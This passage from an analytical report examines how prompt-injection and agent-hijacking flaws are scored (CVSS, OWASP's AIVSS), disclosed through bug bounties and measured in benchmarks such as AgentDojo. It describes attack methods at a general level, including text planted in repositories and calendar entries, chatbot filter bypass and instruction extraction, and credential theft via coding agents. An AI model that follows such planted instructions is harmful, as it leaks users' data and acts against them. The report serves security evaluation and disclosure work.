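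CVSS lets customers adjust a score for their own circumstances using environmental metrics. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, an article for the bug bounty platform Intigriti, argues that these metrics still cover only technical damage. CVSS works well enough when an injection makes a chatbot return another customer's order, because that breaches confidentiality. It doesn't capture the harm when a chatbot produces hateful text on demand, which could be serious for a children's publisher even though no data has leaked and no service has failed. Barlow proposes rating such findings by the customer's own worst outcomes, taking into account how repeatable the findings are. Intigriti sells help with drawing up these ratings, but the point about repeatability is valid regardless of that commercial interest.

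### OWASP's score for agents

The most developed attempt to adapt CVSS is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. Version 0.8 of AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for features of the agent. CVSS 4.0 replaces the earlier scope metric with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and to systems connected to it, which suits agents that pass instructions to one another.

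The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- the reach of its tools
- control through natural language
- use of context from its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- opacity, meaning that nobody can trace why it acted
- memory that lasts between sessions
- changing identity or permissions while running
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

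The ten values add up to a factor sum. The added points, or uplift, are then

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

and the final score is

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 0.5 for a theoretical flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration or a detailed description, and 1 if attackers are using the flaw. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent defences to 0.67 for strong ones that the assessor can show to work. The defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor.

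In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee corrupts the database that a company's public-relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, which is Medium, and a factor sum of 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, which raises the score to 8.9, the top of the High band.

Most of the other examples end with higher scores. CVSS rates three of the first eight as Critical, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical. The AIVSS formula makes this hard to avoid. With the default settings and a factor sum of 7.5, as in three of the eight examples, any flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more becomes Critical. Taken literally, the formula would give 7.3 to a flaw with a CVSS score of 0. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so the scores don't help a company decide which of the seven Critical examples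 to fix first.

AIVSS accounts for permissions through its factors for tools, identity and autonomy, but it may count them twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises the CVSS score because the damage can spread. The agent then also gets the maximum score on two of the ten AIVSS factors for its access to those tools and to other agents in the same development process.

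OWASP's formula has no term for the probability that an attack works, even though OWASP writes that unpredictable agents require a shift from exploitability to probability. Unpredictable behaviour raises the score, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction only occasionally can score higher than one that follows it every time, other things being equal. Evidence of criminal use barely changes the result, because the formula assigns 0.97 to a demonstration and 1 to a real attack. OWASP defends this small difference by arguing that attackers can reuse a published prompt injection with little work.

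OWASP offers little evidence that higher scores go with greater harm. It says the designers chose the lowest mitigation factor by consensus as a provisional value, and that reports from organisations using AIVSS will allow empirical calibration. The worked examples are invented scenarios that show how to calculate a score. Validating the scores would mean having several teams independently score the same real flaws, checking how closely they agreed, and comparing the scores with measured success rates and losses. Until somebody does that, AIVSS is more useful as a checklist of features that make an agent dangerous than as a measurement.

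### Do the people who report flaws exaggerate?

A finder who wants attention, or whose bounty rises with the rating, has a motive to give a high severity score. NIST's comparisons allow a partial check on this. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) covers 22 CVEs from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform that also issues CVE numbers. The CVEs are for software flaws in general, not AI specifically. HackerOne and NIST agreed on 140 of 176 metric values (eight per CVE), or 79.5%.

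Where NIST and HackerOne differed, NIST more often gave the more severe answer. Its differing answers were all more severe for eleven of the CVEs and all milder for six. Four CVEs had differences in both directions, and one had none. These counts give little support to a general charge of inflated severity, at least against HackerOne.

NIST's stated reasons also show that its scores depend partly on how much detail a description gives, so they don't directly measure harm. NIST assumed that data loss was high when a description listed nothing to limit it, and that scope was unchanged when a description identified no security boundary that the attack crossed. A vague description can therefore raise NIST's score on one question and lower it on another. Scope was among the most disputed questions, with eight disagreements in 22 CVEs, and accounted for most of the EchoLeak gap.

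A report can also exaggerate by calling a finding a vulnerability when it isn't one. On 22 December 2025, the security consultancy Pen Test Partners described four security issues in the public chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. Its testers had bypassed the chatbot's filter, obtained its hidden instructions, and made it display unsafe web code in their own browser. They had also found that the server accepted made-up conversation identifiers.

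A developer of software for testing language models objected that most of this was not a vulnerability, because a vulnerability requires an attacker to cross a security boundary and cause demonstrated harm. The testers had not seen another customer's data or changed anyone's booking. The chatbot had no special access, so bypassing its filter only produced different text, and some AI companies publish their hidden instructions anyway. The critic accepted that the unsafe web code was a real bug, but a minor one, because the testers had shown it affecting only themselves. Pen Test Partners had itself said the issues were not desperately serious.

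The critic was right about the demonstrated impact, and CVSS makes the disagreement easy to see. If a scorer treats revealing the hidden instructions as a Low loss of confidentiality, with an attack as easy as EchoLeak's, the score is 5.3. If the scorer decides that the instructions were never confidential, the score is 0. Still, requiring demonstrated harm has a drawback. The testers could not have supplied the missing evidence for the fourth issue, because they were not allowed to try opening other customers' conversations. "Unproven" would have described that issue more fairly than either "vulnerability" or "harmless".

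### Expel's 4.2%

Records of real attacks are another way to check whether people overstate the danger. In August 2026, the security company Expel reviewed more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs from 50 vendors and reported evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. Expel sells security monitoring, and the figure comes from the vulnerabilities its own analysts track.

The 4.2% appears to be a share of the CVEs in ten tools that Expel examined closely, not of all 1,250. Expel's summary counts 33 CVEs with such evidence, all in those ten tools. That is 4.3% of the tools' roughly 770 CVEs, but only 2.6% of 1,250. Expel gives slightly different totals for some tools in different places, which could explain the gap between 4.3% and 4.2%.

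The number 33 is doubtful as a count of exploited flaws. Expel lists the top three CVEs for each of nine tools and the top six for the tenth, Langflow, a program for building agents. Nine products are unlikely to have exactly three exploited flaws each, so 33 is probably the length of a list of priorities, and other CVEs with similar evidence may have gone uncounted.

Expel counts published demonstrations as "evidence", along with high scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Neither is an observed attack. EchoLeak's EPSS estimate was 7.2% in November 2026, although Microsoft runs the service and had already fixed the flaw. STAR Labs lists an EPSS estimate of 0.5% for the Copilot leak with the identical CVSS vector. EchoLeak's greater fame may explain part of that difference.

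The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a stricter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, in which Expel found eleven AI-related entries. Nine of them are among Expel's 33 CVEs and make up about 1.2% of the CVEs for the ten tools. Six of the eleven concern Langflow, and Expel traces these to missing or inadequate checks on who is asking the program to run something. These are ordinary security failures in software for building agents, and an attacker can exploit them without misleading a language model. Neither 4.2% nor 1.2% is a good measure of how often criminals hijack agents through prompt injection.

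### What a lack of known attacks can show

CISA also assessed EchoLeak on 14 June 2025, three days after Microsoft published the flaw. It listed exploitation as "none", whether an attacker could automate the attack as "yes", and technical impact as "total". Given the date, the "none" rating is evidence that no attack was known at the time.

How much weight such an absence can bear depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed an attack. If each attack has an independent chance *d* of coming to light, the chance that *n* attacks all go unnoticed is

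(1 − *d*)^*n*.

If *d* is 5%, the chance that ten attacks would all go unnoticed is about 60%. If *d* were 50%, the chance would be about 0.1%, and a lack of recorded attacks would be good evidence that few had taken place. The value of *d* for agents is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. A hijacked agent uses its own legitimate permissions, so its actions can resemble normal work in the logs. For a hosted service such as Copilot, the vendor holds many of the useful logs.

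Counts of exploited flaws also depend on when they are made. A flaw in Ray, a system for running AI software across many computers, has a CVE number from 2025, but CISA added it to the catalogue only on 17 August 2026. A count based on the catalogue that spring would have classed it as unexploited. Ten of the eleven AI-related entries date from 2026, five of them from July and August. This could be because there were more attacks, more AI software in use or more people looking for attacks, and the catalogue alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

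For a company with limited staff, the short list of exploited flaws is still a sensible place to start. Expel's advice to fix flaws with signs of exploitation first does not depend on the exact percentage, but the other 96% are not necessarily safe.

### Flaws without a number or a score

Severity scores can also be too low, most obviously when a flaw never enters the CVE catalogue. CVE numbers identify flaws in products, but many problems with agents come from how someone set them up. By one count, only one CVE appears among the eight incidents in OWASP's quarterly round-up of AI security incidents for 1 January to 11 April 2026, which would suggest that the catalogue misses most incidents.

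The ratio can't support that conclusion. OWASP states that the round-up is not meant to be exhaustive, and its editors chose major incidents, so the eight can't be used to estimate a general rate. The incidents also differ in kind. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, a summary of the round-up, describes a break-in at Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT as tools and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. This could have happened without a flaw in any AI product, so the lack of a CVE for the chatbots would not be a failure of the catalogue.

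A better example from the same summary is an agent on Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform, which researchers found could misuse its default permissions to read sensitive data and obtain credentials. Every part of such a system may work as designed, and the danger comes from how much access the agent has. According to SC Media, many of the risks in the summary came from misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws. A company that searched only for CVEs could miss them.

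A flaw may also have a CVE number but no independent score. Until 15 April 2026, NIST tried to analyse every CVE in its database, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) explained that it stopped because submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. It analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, telling a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

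NIST now prioritises flaws that could do widespread damage. It lists the rest as "lowest priority" without scheduling an analysis, and it moved its unanalysed backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities keep their priority, and anyone can email NIST to request an analysis of a particular CVE. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

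The change applies to all software, but new AI tools seem especially likely to be affected. A small open-source agent framework may have few users when someone finds a flaw in it, and its developers may not supply a score. The flaw could then stay unscored while the framework spreads, and a company that tells its staff to fix everything scored above 7.0 would miss it. Prompt injection makes this worse, because a little-known agent can have access to the same mailbox as a well-known one.

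NIST also stopped routinely adding its own score when the submitter has already provided one. If Microsoft reported EchoLeak today, the record would probably show only Microsoft's 9.3, and readers wouldn't know that another competent scorer could answer the same eight questions and get 7.5.

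## Bug bounty, disclosure and patch records

A severity score is one of the few things the public learns about a privately reported flaw, but the vendor learns much more. In its bug bounty guidelines, Apple asks for a concise explanation of the flaw and the protection it bypasses, numbered steps to reproduce it, and a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept. For a zero-click attack, the finder must send the complete chain, including the source code. An evaluator could turn such a report into a repeatable test with little further research. But the report goes only to Apple, and a finder who publishes the flaw before Apple has released a fix loses the reward.

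The vendor's staff then try to reproduce the attack, a step that security teams call triage. This is often the only time anyone other than the finder runs it. With an agent, the staff may also learn how often the attack works, but advisories don't normally include that rate. The staff also decide whether the flaw falls within the programme's scope. If they reject the report, outsiders usually hear of it only if the finder writes about it.

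A bounty payment shows that a vendor took a report seriously, but it may leave no public record. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub by planting text in code repositories, and all three companies paid him a bounty. None of them assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so customers who relied on vendors' advisories would not have learned of the attacks.

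Fixes to software that customers download are better documented, because customers need a version number to know whether they have the fix. A fix to a hosted product may leave no record. A published disclosure adds a short description, a date and usually the finder's name. Failed attempts, the vendor's own reruns and the reasons for the scope decision mostly stay private.

### Which flaws vendors accept

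Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors deal with reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by the market research firm Gartner, so the sample probably favours established companies. For each vendor they searched bug bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address.

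Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also counted how often the policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope.

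| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection represents ten acceptances out of 14 mentions. Those ten are less than 4% of the vendors sampled, but the rest would not necessarily reject such a report. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, yet Cursor had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The survey covers only written policies, and vendors' triage staff may be more generous or stricter than those policies.

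Among vendors that excluded AI flaws, eight wanted a demonstrable security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that the results could not be reproduced. Meta's wording was "cannot consistently be reproduced". The reproducibility objection most affects what outsiders can learn about success rates, because it excludes attacks that work only occasionally.

Piao and colleagues also traced 205 changes to AI-related policy text between 2018 and August 2025, and concluded that vendors had addressed AI flaws later than academics had. Some of the early dates look doubtful. For example, they list the software company Asana as accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, about two years before Willison coined the term.

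The survey is already out of date on at least one important vendor. It listed OpenAI among the companies that sent AI problems to an unpaid channel, and quoted the company's argument that such problems were not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers hijacked agents (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them. Quinn reported in the technology publication DIGIT that the top payment at launch was $7,500, compared with $100,000 in OpenAI's separate bounty for conventional security flaws.

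OpenAI's rule for agents is unusual because it sets a numerical threshold. An outsider's text must hijack the victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive data, and this must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. A reader can therefore infer more about an attack's success rate from a report accepted under this rule than from a conference video. However, the rule doesn't specify how many attempts to make. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, while one with a true rate of 60% would have about a 17% chance of missing the threshold. With a hundred attempts, the attack with the 40% rate would have only about a 3% chance of passing.

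A reproducibility threshold is reasonable for a triage team, since engineers will struggle to confirm a fix for something they can seldom reproduce. It is a poor definition of danger, though, because an attacker who can easily reach many agents can profit from an attack that succeeds much less often.

GitHub decides whether a report is in scope partly based on who chose the text that the AI tool read. If a user gives the tool content that contains an injection, GitHub normally treats this as the user's responsibility because "the user decided to trust that content". GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and can't vouch for all of them. Its reasoning works for a program that someone downloads and runs, but people often ask an agent to read something because they don't know what is in it. The rule is also difficult to apply to an agent that starts automatically whenever a stranger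 files a bug report, because no user chose to trust the report.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes an attack in which coding agents come to accept malicious code as safe to run. The researchers noted that their report was outside the scope of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies. Anyone who used the two companies' bounty records to estimate how often researchers hijack agents would probably miss this attack.

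### Report floods

Many of these rules changed during 2026 because of a flood of reports written with AI. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published far more about its incoming reports than most companies do about theirs. Although curl isn't an AI agent, people who find flaws in agents depend on the same platforms and the same kind of triage.

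curl had paid for vulnerabilities since 2019. It stopped on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also moved its reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, admitted that this had been a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without payment.

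Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's account in April, reports that the volume doubled again after the return, while the share of real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15–16%, so maintainers have to examine six or seven reports to find one. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports that curl had recently received involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate. The models were improving over the same months, so curl's experience alone isn't enough to show whether ending the bounty raised the quality of the reports.

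Accurate reports were harder for curl to handle than bad ones, because its maintainers could not safely discard them. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*, and postponed its next release by two weeks to make room for the backlog. In late October it was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. On 5 November Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own analysis rated 44 of them low and one medium, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

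GitHub (2026) split its bug bounty into a public programme and a permanent, invitation-only VIP programme from 27 July. The public programme now pays from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, while the VIP programme pays from $1,000 to $30,000 or more. Researchers can qualify for an invitation with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. Newcomers may submit up to four reports while they establish a record on HackerOne. According to The Hacker News' calculations in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), public payments fell by at least half at every severity level.

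Apple limited the number of reports a researcher can have open at once. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) linked the change to unvalidated AI findings. Apple's guidelines do not state the limit, but they threaten a 180-day pause for anyone who repeatedly submits such findings. According to 9to5Mac, Apple told the Financial Times that researchers "can easily request an increase". The same 9to5Mac article shows why a cap worries people. Apple contacted a group called Bynario and started to review its findings, which included a way to take full control of a Mac, only after the newspaper's reporting.

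In November, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its bug bounty ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than fourfold on average, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. An exceptional critical finding can earn a base reward of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. A good report earns a multiplier, and OpenAI particularly values a reliable proof of concept. OpenAI's engineers also use its models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, so the company may be able to handle more reports than a small open-source team could.

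These changes make the number of reports, bounties or CVEs a risky measure of danger. The curl project expected to publish nearly 50 CVEs in 2026, a record. Stenberg (2026) complained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that AI tools were finding flaws in combinations of options that nobody was likely to use. The project can't refuse to give these flaws CVE numbers, because someone else would then assign them through the CVE system's appeals process. At GitHub, a finding that leads to a code fix but has little security impact now earns company merchandise rather than cash. If GitHub's public bounty pays for fewer agent flaws in 2027, the new rewards could account for the whole decline.

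The stricter rules have helped more reports establish that a flaw exists. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept, and Stenberg finds that AI-assisted reports often include a good one, which used to take finders a lot of work. Among these programmes' published requirements, only OpenAI's 50% rule covers how often an attack on an agent succeeds.

### One weakness in three coding agents

At Black Hat in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Developers can set up these agents to run automatically on GitHub, for instance to sort incoming bug reports, and the agents often have access to the project's passwords and keys. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, explains that the three products shared a weakness in which a part of the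 system with more power relied on an earlier part's judgement that something was safe.

Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories with the default settings, so none of them could blame a customer's configuration. The three companies responded differently.

| Product | Outcome shown | Vendor's response | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ran the attacker's code; leaked credentials | Several patches, as Meged found new routes | CVE-2026-54316 |
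| Gemini CLI | Leaked credentials, with a possible route to tampering with the software | Redesigned which files and commands the agent trusts | Advisory with a severity score of 10.0 |
| Codex | Carried the attacker's instructions into a more powerful stage of the work | Separated the stages in OpenAI's own repository and documented the risk | No CVE in the press accounts |

Anthropic's record is less complete than it looks. Meged found three flaws, the second and third each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. The advisory for CVE-2026-54316, which GitLab has copied, describes a covert channel through which an attacker could extract files and other data, which matches the third flaw. It thanks Novee and says that users with automatic updates already have the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates the record to 23 June and gives the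 fixed version as 2.1.163. Someone who read only this entry would learn about a data leak, but not that an earlier attack had run code or that two earlier patches had failed to protect the credentials.

Google published its advisory on 24 April, more than three months before the talk. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces it, with the maximum severity score and a description of the changes to Gemini CLI's trust settings. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, calls this a breaking change, one that could stop customers' existing set-ups from working until they adjusted them. Google probably would not have risked that disruption for a flaw it considered trivial.

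OpenAI's response is the hardest to classify. Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities have been patched. In Underhill's account, though, OpenAI hardened its own repository, where Meged had demonstrated the attack, and documented that the instruction file used in the attack is an untrusted input. OpenAI apparently left customers to harden their own workflows, so other organisations that run Codex in several stages may still be exposed. Leaving this to customers is defensible if the file works as designed and the danger comes from how a workflow shares it.

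Vendors can disagree about the same report. The security company Wiz told six makers of coding assistants about a flaw it named GhostApproval. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it high or critical and fixed it, and names no others that did. Comparing products by their number of acknowledged flaws therefore partly measures how readily each vendor acknowledges them.

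### What a fix does to the evidence

A fix protects users, but it also removes the system an evaluator would need to check the original finding. How much is lost depends on where the vulnerable part was. In Claude Code, that part runs on the user's machine, so an evaluator could install a version older than 2.1.163. But the language model runs on Anthropic's servers, so a rerun could fail because the model is newer.

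A fairer test would run the old and new versions many times each, on the same day and with the same model. If the attack succeeds in 18 of 20 runs on the old version and in none on the new one, the update very likely stopped it, although other changes in the update could have contributed. The Codex attack may be easier to reconstruct because OpenAI changed its own workflow, and an evaluator could build another with the old layout.

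The three Claude Code flaws also show why blocking one published example is not enough. If an evaluator had rerun Meged's first attack 30 times after the first patch and it had failed every time, they could have correctly concluded, with 95% confidence, that this exact attack succeeded less than about 10% of the time. As a measure of the product's security, that result would have been badly misleading, because Meged went on to get credentials out by two other routes.

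It would help to score the outcome of an attack rather than the route. An evaluator could place a fake key in the project and use a state check to record whether it reached an outsider. The evaluator would also have to decide how hard the attacker should try, because a patched agent that survives ten minutes of attack might not survive a week. Meged, a determined researcher, got past two patches by a well-resourced vendor, but the public record does not show whether the second and third routes took an afternoon or a month to find.

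Other people now look for gaps in a fix as soon as it appears. Whenever curl announces new CVEs, according to Stenberg, "an army of AI-using researchers" feeds the fixes to their models to search for similar mistakes and omissions. Each variant they find helps an evaluator test whether the developers removed the weakness or only one instance of it. These searches also shorten the time that a partial fix offers any safety.

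### When to publish

The argument for coordinated disclosure is that publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers while users can do little to protect themselves. This argument is strongest for hosted products, where the vendor can fix every customer's copy at once and a few weeks' silence does the public little harm. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. It does not pay finders who publish early, which gives them a financial reason to wait, however long the fix takes.

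Delaying disclosure protects users much less if someone else is likely to find the same flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of discovering it independently each day. Over 90 days, the chance is about 9%. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance rises to about 60%. Nobody knows the real figures for agents, but Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have found and reported the same 45 problems if curl had not asked Anthropic to scan its code.

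curl acted on this reasoning. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start and kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg hopes that more people will help to assess the reports and spot an incomplete fix before its release, and that organisations which distribute curl can prepare sooner. He accepts that criminals get a slightly longer opportunity, which is why the policy stops short of serious flaws. The obvious objection is that a finder might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. Stenberg considers this unlikely, since it is "basically unheard of" for researchers to understate a problem, and over 90% of recent submissions turned out to be below high severity.

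This policy is harder to apply to agents. The public can inspect the fix for a minor bug in curl, but a published prompt injection may keep working after small changes to its wording. The severity of an agent flaw also depends heavily on what each customer has connected to the agent, so a maintainer can't be as confident that publishing a "medium" flaw is harmless.

A stronger reason to publish agent flaws once the vendor has acted is that customers copy the vendor's default settings. Meged's attacks worked on those defaults. Organisations that had built similar workflows could not know to change them until someone told them, and in the Codex case a fix on OpenAI's side was not enough. Google's April advisory gave its customers a chance to act well before the details were presented on stage. The vendors that paid Guan bounties issued no advisories, so they gave their customers no comparable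 warning. Publishing also puts pressure on vendors that ignore reports, which was one of the motives behind the Month of AI Bugs.

The case for withholding the working text of an attack is stronger than the case for withholding news of it. A customer deciding whether to disconnect an agent needs to know the affected product and version, the conditions under which the attack works and the harm it can do, but not its exact wording. Evaluators do need the wording, which the finder could share with them under an agreement. Disclosing nothing mainly benefits the vendor, particularly when the weakness has no lasting fix, because the delay would then have no natural end.

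### A standard flaw report

Finders would preserve much of the missing evidence if they recorded it in a common format. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report for flaws in general-purpose AI systems. It has fields for the system and its version, the circumstances in which the flaw appeared, a description, the policy that the behaviour violates, and estimates of the flaw's severity and prevalence. Finders add a proof of concept for a security vulnerability, or examples and a statistical argument for a problem that shows up only across many outputs, such as biased answers.

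The prevalence field is the most valuable addition for agents because their behaviour varies from run to run. With an entry such as "12 successes in 20 attempts on this version, with approvals switched off", a vendor could check its fix and an evaluator could compare a later rerun with the original. An estimate of prevalence without these details would be much less useful, since a finder could base it on only two attempts.

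Longpre and colleagues also proposed that developers run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and that shared infrastructure be built to pass a report on to every company it affects. The Black Hat case supports the second proposal, because Meged had to find the same weakness separately in three companies' products. Piao and colleagues similarly recommended that companies building on someone else's model forward relevant reports to the model's developer, or tell researchers where to send them.

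Practice has moved some way in this direction. Piao and colleagues found legal protection in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. OpenAI's 50% rule requires a finder to consider prevalence, and Apple requires a report to state the conditions for starting an attack. But the published rules of OpenAI, GitHub and Apple do not mention the standard form, and their requirements differ. GitHub asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker can achieve. A report could meet these requirements without naming the model behind the agent or reporting any failed attempts.

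The floods of reports make a fixed form more useful but harder to adopt. The form would help triage staff compare reports and spot duplicates, and Stenberg complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of repetitive lines. But a language model can easily make up a plausible number for the prevalence field. Vendors could trust that number only if the finder attached the logs of every attempt, including the failures, so that they could check some of them.

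## Controlled tests: benchmarks designed by researchers

Researchers who build their own test control the agent's tools, the data it reads and the attack, so they can count the failed attempts that reports on real products usually leave out. *AgentDojo* is the model case for prompt injection. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it as a framework that other researchers could extend with new tasks, attacks and defences.

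### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The workspace, for example, has a mailbox, a calendar and a cloud drive full of invented data. The agent reads and changes this data through tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email or listing a day's appointments. The four environments have 74 tools in total.

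Each security test combines a user's task, an attacker's goal and a place where outside text can enter. The user might ask how many appointments they have on 15 May, while the attacker wants the agent to delete a file. The attacker's text could sit in a calendar entry that the agent must read to answer. Every user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so a tester can check that the agent will come across the planted text.

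After the run, one check of the environment's state determines whether the agent did the user's task, and another determines whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The drawback is having to write a check for every user task and every attacker goal.

The 2024 version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives the number of security tests:

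40 × 6 (workspace) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (bank) = 629.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent gets three user tasks in the workspace. It attempts each task once without an attack and once against each of two attacker goals.

| Run | User's task | Attacker's goal | Task done? | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count appointments | None | Yes | – |
| 2 | List a meeting's guests | None | Yes | – |
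| 3 | Copy a document | None | No | – |
| 4 | Count appointments | Delete a file | Yes | No |
| 5 | Count appointments | Email a stranger | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | List a meeting's guests | Delete a file | Yes | No |
| 7 | List a meeting's guests | Email a stranger | No | Yes |
| 8 | Copy a document | Delete a file | No | No |
| 9 | Copy a document | Email a stranger | No | Yes |

AgentDojo reports three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, here 2 of 3, or 67%. The attack succeeded in three of the six security tests (runs 5, 7 and 9), so the attack success rate is 50%. Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Only runs 4 and 6 qualify, so the rate is 2 of 6, or 33%. Run 5 doesn't count because the agent answered the user but also emailed the stranger.

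The runs without an attack serve as controls. The agent failed to copy the document in both run 3 and run 8, so the attack probably didn't cause the failure in run 8. Run 8 isn't good evidence that the agent can resist an attack, either. Even an agent that couldn't do anything would have an attack success rate of 0%, and this one may have broken down before it could delete anything.

The 50% also depends on which goals the tester included. The agent emailed the stranger every time and never deleted a file. If the tester added two more goals that always failed, the rate would fall to 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, although the agent would be just as easy to hijack.

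Six tests are too few for a reliable estimate. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 88%. With 629 tests, the interval would extend only about four points either side of 50%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the tests share 27 goals and so aren't independent.

In the first published results, attack success depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 92% of the Slack tests, where attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned. One travel attack, which required the model to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and then email out the user's personal details, never succeeded against it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried.

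These 2024 scores are out of date. At the time, every model solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks when there was no attack, but by February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 88.66%.

### The government versions

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, made its own version of AgentDojo to study agent hijacking. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* lists the changes. The institute fixed bugs, removed some low-quality tasks and added attacks that try to steal large amounts of data. It also added a terminal, where an attacker might get the agent to run commands. The maintainers of the original AgentDojo adopted most of the bug fixes and the data-theft tests.

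The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes this extended version in its public collection of evaluations, where anyone can run it with a single command. UK AISI's documentation page, *AgentDojo*, compares a June 2025 rerun with scores from the original project's leaderboard.

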